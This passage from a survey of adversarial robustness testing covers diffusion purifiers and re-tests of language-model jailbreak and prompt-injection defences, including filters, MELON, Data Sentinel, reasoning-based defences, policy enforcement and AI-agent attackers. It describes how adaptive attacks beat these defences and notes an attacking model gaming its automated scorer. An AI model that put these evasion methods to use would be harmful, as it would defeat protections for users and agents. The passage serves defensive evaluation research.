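Some defences retrain the model on the inputs they receive. BPDA does not work against them, because no simple function resembles a training run. The attacker's altered pictures must also fool a model that the defender will train on those same pictures, so pictures that fool the current model may fail against the retrained one.

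*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* proposes an attack on a growing set of models. The attacker alters the pictures to fool the starting model, runs the defender's retraining procedure on them, and adds the resulting model to the set. The attacker then alters the pictures again to fool every model in the set at once, and repeats the cycle. Finally, the attacker keeps the pictures that did the most damage. Pictures that fool many related models are likely to also fool the defender's next model, even though the defender's private random numbers make it slightly different.

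This attack was not needed against DENT, a defence that adjusts a small number of the model's parameters to make its answers more confident. When AutoAttack was applied directly to DENT, the defence appeared to raise one adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy from 57.3 to 80.1 per cent. Transferring examples from a plain PGD attack on the static model, tuned to produce confident errors, reduced that to 58.4 per cent. Across seven such classifiers, DENT always added less than three percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the order in which pictures arrived, DENT failed completely.

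A second defence trains a new model for every batch so that clean and attacked pictures look alike in its internal features. Its accuracy was 66.6 per cent under AutoAttack, 54.0 under an attack on only the most recent model, and 5.5 under the attack on the growing set of models. The defence that retrains around each single input fell to 8 per cent on an ordinary classifier. On a robust classifier it scored 39.6 per cent, below the 44.3 that the classifier scored alone.

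One defence still improved robustness under an adaptive attack. When a batch arrives, the defender adversarially trains a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker trained ten models in the same way and attacked them together, but the resulting images did not transfer well to the defender's new model. Robust accuracy was 54.1 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for a single adversarially trained model. This is the best evidence that private randomness drawn after the attack can help, as the theory suggests. But the defender must do a full training run for every batch, and an attacker who trained more than ten models might do better.

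### Diffusion purification: from 70 per cent to below 50

Diffusion models learn to turn pure noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a purifier named DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked picture x with random noise z,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

then runs the denoising process from x_t and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the defender adds more noise. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases, so enough noise will drown any small alteration. Too much noise also destroys the cat or ship in the picture. In one typical setting, with 100 out of 1,000 noising steps, a is about 0.9 and the noise is roughly five times as large as the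 largest alteration the attacker may make.

DiffPure attracted interest because it works with an existing classifier and doesn't depend on the type of attack, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks used in training. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

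Nie and colleagues had tried to test their defence properly. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps requires storing all the network's internal values at every step, which takes too much memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

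Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter denoising process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that the gradient computation fits in memory. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged over 20 random runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4 per cent with adjoint gradients and 46.8 per cent with theirs. AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had used, still left it at 63.6 per cent with Lee and Kim's gradients, so the choice of attack mattered too. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6 per cent under BPDA to 24.1 per cent in their tests.

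Weak testing had also misled designers into thinking that GDMP became more robust when they steered its denoising process to keep the result close to the original input. Under the stronger attack, GDMP scored 38.4 per cent without steering and only 6.9 per cent with one version of it, probably because steering towards the input also steers towards the attacker's alterations.

The comparison with adversarial training also changed. Lee and Kim's improved purifier reached 55.8 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an adversarially trained classifier of the same size reached 66.0 under PGD. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 69.0 to 58.2 per cent. On ImageNet, their purifier reached 42.2 per cent, slightly more than the best of three adversarially trained models at 39.1, although the attack on the purifier ran for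 only 20 steps.

Later testers used checkpointing to make computing exact gradients practical. The attacker stores only the image at each denoising step, then recomputes the network's internal values one step at a time while working backwards through the steps. This takes longer but needs much less memory. *ADBM* (2024) gives 45.8 per cent for DiffPure with exact gradients, and Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 45.7. Lee and Kim's approximation had therefore come very close to the exact-gradient result.

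But checkpointing is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding errors meant that the denoising network ran at slightly different time settings on the forward and backward passes. None computed the gradient through the steering process, which mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only for steering. Its inventors had reported 92.7 per cent robust accuracy. Because the steering is itself a gradient, an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. Kassis and colleagues computed them and purified each attacked picture 128 times with MimicDiffusion. The classifier labelled all 128 copies correctly for only 2.7 per cent of the pictures, and a majority vote over the copies was right for 25.8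 per cent.

### What counts as a successful attack on a random defence

The gap between those two results comes from the rule for success, which matters as much as the gradients. A random purifier may label the same attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it makes a mistake with probability p each time, an attacker who submits the picture k times succeeds at least once with probability

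1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an adversarial picture has a 20 per cent chance of fooling the classifier each time it is purified, a test that purifies it once will usually record a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that, with DiffPure as the defence, 46 per cent of pictures fooled the classifier on some purifications but not others.

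| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | The attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purified copy gets the wrong label | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | One purified copy gets the wrong label | 46.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purified copy gets the wrong label | 48.1 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purified copy gets the wrong label | 45.7 |
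| Du and colleagues | Exact | The average over 50 copies gives the wrong label | 42.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | The majority of 10 copies get the wrong label | 39.5 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of 10 copies gets the wrong label | 17.2 |

The tests used different samples of pictures and in some cases different classifiers, so gaps of a few points mean little. Apart from the original claim, the results for a single copy agree closely. The much lower figure of 17.2 per cent measures something different, and is the relevant one for a service where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kassis and colleagues note that a login system may block someone after ten attempts, while a spammer can often keep trying. If the defender can purify each input several times and take a vote, the results for averages and majorities are more relevant.

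Testers also disagree about whether diffusion purifiers need specially designed attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that EOT can fail because it assumes that different runs of the purifier share a weakness. If half the runs fail when a colour value goes up and the other half when it goes down, the average gradient is close to zero. Their attack gives more weight to runs that do share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and found almost no benefit. Against majority voting, it beat the ordinary attack by 3 pictures out of 256 on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP. Du and colleagues got a similar result when they reran *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds extra objectives at intermediate denoising steps. It left DiffPure's accuracy at 55.5 per cent, ten points higher than their own simpler attack did. On this evidence, correct gradients matter more than special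 attack designs.

Kassis and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with majority voting to about 3 per cent, using smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. Noise hides such changes less well than it hides scattered ones. This attack limits how different the picture may look on a perceptual measure, rather than how much each colour value may change, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

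### Where adaptive image defences stand in 2025 and 2026

No purifier has yet performed well against an attacker with full access. *FlowPure* (2025) presents a purifier that beats DiffPure under the attack of Wang and colleagues, but concludes that none of the methods it compares works against an attacker with full gradient access. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent on CIFAR-10 and below 17 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues, a purifier based on an energy-based model, another type of image generator, was only 6 per cent accurate when they averaged over 50 copies.

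Testing of new diffusion purifiers has improved. *NADD* (2026) uses Lee and Kim's shorter process with 20 random runs, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 attack steps and 20 runs. The computation required is still a constraint, so *NADD* reports robust accuracy for only 512 images. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier's accuracy was 69 per cent under an attack with approximate gradients, no lower than without an attack. Exact gradients reduced its worst-case accuracy to 14.1 per cent, but the experiment took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

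Some papers still test defences with attacks that don't take the defence into account. Several recent defences protect CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. *ATAC* (2025) tests its defence with two attacks designed specifically against it, with full access to its components. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) instead attacks CLIP without any defence, then checks whether the defences correct the resulting pictures. It argues that this is realistic because an attacker may have the public model without knowing what protection a company has added. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar argument for a defence that learns from the test stream, and leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

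Some attackers don't know about the defence they face, but a defence that works only against them depends on secrecy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much that secrecy can matter for AI agents that operate web shops by looking at screenshots, when an attacker controls pictures on the page. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40 per cent if the attacker did not know about the compression and 8 per cent if they did. For a defence that adds random noise, the figures were 40 and 12 per cent. The samples are small, and the 8 per cent figure could plausibly be between 2 and 17 per cent, but the drop is too large to be chance. A seller who guessed that the agent used ordinary JPEG compression could get most of this advantage without inside information.

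### What full-access tests leave open

A defence that does badly against an attacker with full access may still withstand a restricted one. With Lee and Kim's own purifier, accuracy was 90.2 per cent on clean pictures and 55.8 per cent against PGD with gradients, but 89.4 per cent against Square, an attack that uses only the classifier's scores. A black-box attack designed for random defences might do more damage than Square, so the 89.4 per cent may be too high. The defence of Alfarra and colleagues lost its advantage over its static model even under restricted access. Both were 66.6 per cent accurate against an attack that used only labels and made up to 10,000 queries.

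These tests also provide little evidence of how much effort an outsider would need. The attack on the defence of Yoon and colleagues used ten steps with 200 gradient computations each, or about 2,000 per picture. Online services do not give outsiders gradients, so an outsider would have to estimate them from queries or build a surrogate model. Full-access tests set no query budget, so they cannot show whether the accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier would be closer to 56 or 89 per cent against an outsider with a thousand queries.

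## Re-tests of language model defences

Most of the successful attacks on image defences used gradients, which are much less useful against language models. An attacker can change a colour value by a tiny amount, but text has to change by whole words or fragments of words, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore relied mainly on attacks that work directly on text when they re-tested twelve language model defences in October 2025. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' own tests, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them.

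### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nine of the twelve defences act at inference. Three add text to what the model receives. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material so that the model keeps following it, and RPO adds a passage optimised by computer to prevent harmful replies. Four are filters. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless and malicious text, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden test on incoming text and depend on the attacker not knowing about it.

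Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are training-time defences. Their developers trained models on examples of attacks, hoping the models would also learn to resist new ones.

No common test covers all these defences, so Nasr and colleagues mostly used the benchmark that each defence's inventors had chosen. For the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, this was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested eight of the prompt injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, which places an AI agent in a simulated workplace with tools such as email and a calendar. The benchmark plants an injection in something the agent reads, then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. StruQ's test measures only whether an attacker can make the model print a fixed phrase, and Data Sentinel's measures whether an attacker can switch the model from one text-sorting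 task to another.

They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, from four families that differ in what the attacker can use.

| Attack | What the attacker can use | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Full access to the model | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, word probabilities and the published description of the defence | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
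| Automated search | Outputs, plus a filter's verdict and confidence score | The eight tested on AgentDojo |
| People | Outputs and a live view of the agent's reasoning and actions | The eight tested on AgentDojo |

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attempt, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The attack runs 32 such sessions for each case and adjusts the attacking model's parameters to favour attempts that scored well. The search attack leaves the attacking model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes eight variants at a time, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the next round starts from the best variants, up to a limit of 800 queries.

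These attackers had more information than most outsiders would. A service that shows users only a refusal does not reveal its filter's confidence score.

### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The trained-in defences did no better than the others. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. RPO failed in 98 per cent of cases under reinforcement learning and 96 per cent under the gradient attack.

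Data Sentinel shows that a defence can look strong if testing stops too early. The defence prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Its inventors had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. The reinforcement learning attack also scored uniformly low at first. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attack then improved quickly. By the end, the attacker could make the model do the wrong task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

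Nasr and colleagues tested seven inference-time defences on AgentDojo, using both the benchmark's standard fixed attack and their own search. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent for two underlying models. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could still complete with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
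|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence would have appeared perfect when tested on that model with that attack.

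PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it blocked so much harmless material that the agent completed barely half as many tasks as before. A well-written injection looks like ordinary business text, so a filter strict enough to catch it will also block a lot of real business text.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences did not make models more robust. That fits the Gemini results but not all of the GPT-5 Mini ones, where Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the search attack's results vary a lot from run to run, and they ran it only once per scenario, so the benefit may not be real. They expect a larger budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

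The search attack usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the attack failed, so they understate how much work a defence causes for an attacker.

The results cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. Getting a model to print a fixed phrase, for example, is a much smaller achievement than getting it to send someone's private email to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, so a 95 per cent success rate means that a well-equipped attacker can usually beat the defence, not that 95 per cent of real attempts would succeed.

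Automated scoring could also cause errors. In the StruQ test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase, so a higher score was not evidence of whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

### What it is worth to know the defence

MELON provides a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from that material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

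With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search attack always succeeded without MELON. With MELON in place, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence. Some injections happened to work in the first run and do nothing in the second. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and code, the search quickly found injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95 per cent.

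Secrecy therefore provided most of MELON's protection, but not much protection in total. The defender could vary the harmless request with each use, but Nasr and colleagues did not test whether that would help.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants submitted injections one at a time through a web page and watched the agent respond. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

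The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The participants collectively also needed fewer queries.

This comparison favours the human participants, because it sets the best of several hundred attempts against a single run of the search. If 100 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. Individual participants' results were much closer to the search's. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, while the search beat the other two. The collective figure is still the relevant one for a company whose product is open to the public, because the company faces many attackers and any of them can share what they find.

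The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower, but it is a poor measure of the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it, although PromptGuard can only block text and is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The participants' skill and effort varied between challenges, and a few beginners who make many failed submissions can lower the rate considerably. The rates for GPT-5 Mini were mostly below 1 per cent, but a participant who makes hundreds of submissions may still succeed.

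### Extra reasoning as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied making models reason for longer as a defence, which none of the twelve defences does. They tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied only how much the models reasoned before answering, with no extra training against attacks.

Many of the tests used tasks with one clearly correct answer. For example, a model had to solve a sum while ignoring any text between two markers, where the attacker had written instructions to answer 42. The attacks ranged from fixed prompts containing many examples of the wrong behaviour to prompts that a language model could revise up to 25 times. For a given amount of attacking effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in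 most settings where the model read a web page containing planted instructions.

Longer reasoning helped even against an attacker with white-box access who could insert arbitrary numerical vectors in place of words, which no ordinary customer can do. The models were still not secure, because an attacker who could insert enough of these vectors succeeded almost every time.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

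| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the true ratio could be a good deal smaller or larger, and the middle levels show no trend. Even at the highest level, attackers succeeded after about two dozen attempts on average.

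Reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. It improved results against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but an attacking language model that could rewrite the harmful questions succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information, and the automated judge counted this as a success even though OpenAI's policy may allow it. This explanation is plausible, but it means the test cannot show that reasoning stops an adaptive jailbreak.

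They also found that attackers can interfere with the reasoning itself. A prompt designed to reduce reasoning made o1-mini much more vulnerable, although o1-preview mostly resisted it. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops. A defender can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning.

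#### When attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment on twelve smaller open models. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens, from 100 to 16,000. When they judged only the final answer, longer reasoning usually helped against prompt injection and against attempts to extract a secret from the system prompt. One model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35 per cent of injections with the shortest reasoning and 75 per cent with the longest. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests, which agrees with the results for OpenAI's models.

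When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, the result reversed, and longer reasoning made models less robust. Each extra token of reasoning is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants, just as each resubmission of a picture is another chance to fool a random purifier. If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the overall chance is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. In their tests of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the share of injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as the reasoning grew longer. The model's protection of secrets fell by roughly 60 percentage points.

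How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a password or dangerous instructions, reading them in the reasoning is as good as reading them in the answer. But an attacker who plants an injection usually wants the model to do something, and gains nothing if the model considers the instruction and then ignores it, as Wu and colleagues point out. The steep fall for injections therefore overstates the practical danger.

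Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it can then take a harmful action before giving its final answer. In a simulation of such tool use, one model's resistance fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People can also extract hidden reasoning. Participants in a competition that Wu and colleagues cite did so at least ten times for both o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

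The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule but has little benefit for harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were fixed and simple, so the gains they found may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

Later evidence suggests that the benefit of extra computation at inference depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it added more robustness to models that were already robust, for instance because of adversarial training. The paper proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. On this account, reasoning adds to training-time protection but cannot replace it.

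The competition run by Nasr and colleagues offers a rough check on whether reasoning helps a model resist adaptive human attackers. It included Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off, and five of the challenges used no defence. With reasoning on, the share of successful submissions was higher in three of those five challenges and lower in two. These weren't controlled comparisons, but they show no large, consistent benefit from reasoning.

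*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested what an adaptive attacker gains from seeing the target model's reasoning. Four Gemini models each faced the same automated attacker in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries per scenario. For the two least capable models, visible reasoning raised the attacker's success rate by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The rate rose from 27 to 39 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0 to 8 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. All four models used a high level of reasoning throughout, so the experiment does not show how much the reasoning itself protected them.

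### Enforcing rules outside the model

Another kind of defence limits what the model can do when an injection fools it. An ordinary program between the agent and its tools checks every action against a policy before allowing it. Because this program is not a language model, an attacker cannot change what it allows by rewording the injection. Amer and colleagues recommend this approach on theoretical grounds.

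One such system, Progent, checks which tool the agent is trying to use and with what details, such as the recipient of a payment. Another, CaMeL, makes the agent plan its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar systems because, in most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan and the attack would have failed automatically. They add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

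Narisetty, Kore and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) that confidence in these systems was premature. Progent's developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and CaMeL's had reported no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. But these figures came from attacks that predated the defences, and such tests had already given misleading results for filters and prompts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which evaluated another such system, FORGE, also used one of the benchmark's fixed attacks in its AgentDojo comparison.

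The paper's abstract overstates the case by saying that every defence of this type has faced only static tests. The body of the paper mentions that Progent's inventors had attacked the part of their system that uses a language model to write the policy, with success rates between about 0.5 and 4.2 per cent. A more careful claim is that nobody had put these systems through a common, independent test in which the attacker knows the policy.

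Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds such security tools, then ran a small test of Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step so that the policy-writing model would permit it. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

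An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They say the result is consistent with Progent being hard to beat but does not establish it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45 to 27 per cent, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

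Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test of ten defences on several models. Over six rounds, their attacker plants an injection, learns only how often it succeeded, and asks a language model to diagnose the failures and write a better injection. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from zero under the fixed attack to 28.0 per cent against PIGuard, and from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent against DataFilter, another filter.

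Most of the systems that restrict an agent's actions held up much better. Progent's rate was 7.7 per cent, no higher than under the fixed attack, compared with 52.4 per cent for an agent with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five main models. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge incoming instructions. Its rate more than doubled on all three models the paper concentrates on, reaching 9.0 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra weakness seems to come from that language model, which an attacker can influence with words.

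The difference was greatest when users let the material the agent was reading determine what it did, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54 per cent of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17 per cent when the user had specified everything. An injection on a to-do list can look like another item, so a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. The rate was at most 11 per cent on every type of task for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, a similar system designed by Ma and several of the same colleagues. However, on many open-ended tasks Progent and DRIFT only let the agent read information, which stops the attacker but may also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

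These results show that *guardscope* (2026) is wrong to describe the test by Narisetty and colleagues as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. They also support the view that rules enforced by ordinary code are harder to beat than filters. But Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence it faced and had only six rounds, while Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template on a weak model. Neither test combined knowledge of the defence with a large budget, unlike Nasr and colleagues' tests of the twelve earlier defences.

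Even if they work perfectly, these systems cannot prevent some attacks. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, a poisoned document leads the agent to write a misleading summary, which involves no forbidden action. A user may also paste in text from an attacker, and the system will then treat it as the user's own. Some tasks require the agent to act on outside material, such as adding a meeting proposed in an email to the user's calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

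### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated, because each defence needed its own attack. By early 2025 AI agents could do a small part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent could break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research projects. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21 per cent) but fewer of the exercises (54 per cent), so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real research code.

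Agents have since developed new attacks as well as applying known ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated AI research discovered attack algorithms for language models that outperform earlier ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 had revealed all their secrets within ten rounds.

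Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use 16 agents that work in teams, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. Together, the agents can make up to 320 queries per scenario. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the agents made the target perform an unrelated action, with the target's reasoning hidden.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
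|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

A model that looks secure against one attacker can fail against a more capable one with the same number of queries. When Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was hidden, a copy of the same model broke it in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries, while no other attacker, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded in more than about 3 per cent. Any measured success rate can therefore go out of date, since better attacking models keep appearing.

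The agents also succeeded more often when they could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded in 65 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries without stored strategies, and in 95 per cent with them. Tests that make the attacker start afresh in every scenario do not measure this improvement.

Automated attackers may now outperform people, but the evidence is incomplete. Kurakin and colleagues say that human testing is close to its limit, because attacks from an earlier public competition now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This was a static test that reused old attacks, so it does not show how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to the newer models.

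The high rates in the table also do not measure the risk to users of Google's services. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions, such as logging a health reading, chosen so that the target could not refuse just because an action looked dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's protections around its Gemini models. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those protections on, and a version of their attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them. That attacker had only 25 queries per scenario, less than a tenth of the full budget, so the protections have not been tested against the strongest version of the attack.

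## Experiments where the attacker sees only outputs

An attacker who sees only an online service's outputs usually needs hundreds or thousands of queries. The defender can therefore also look for patterns in the queries, or distort the answers to mislead the attacker. Most experiments on these two defences use image classifiers.

### Why attacks send many similar queries

If a service returns scores, the attacker can follow the margin, which is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class t:

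L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_t(x).

The classifier gives the wrong label once the margin falls below zero. Square Attack, one of the most efficient attacks of this kind, changes a randomly placed square of the picture, keeps the change if it lowers the margin, and tries another square. Each query is therefore nearly identical to the best picture so far.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to explore the boundary where the label changes. HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack, first finds a point on this boundary. It then adds many tiny random changes uᵢ to that point and averages them,

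(1/n) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ,

where δ sets the size of the changes and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still right. The average approximates the direction in which the classifier is weakest. The attack takes a step that way and starts again. Over nine-tenths of its queries go into such probing, and they differ from one another only by faint noise.

The first label-only attack, published in 2018, needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small alteration to a large photograph. Later attacks reduced this by a factor of ten to a thousand. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports a median of 1,752 queries for HopSkipJump under one limit on the alteration and 3,591 under another. RayS, a newer attack, needed 328 under the second limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports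 more than 20,000 for HopSkipJump. The count depends heavily on how small the final alteration has to be.

### How stateful detection works

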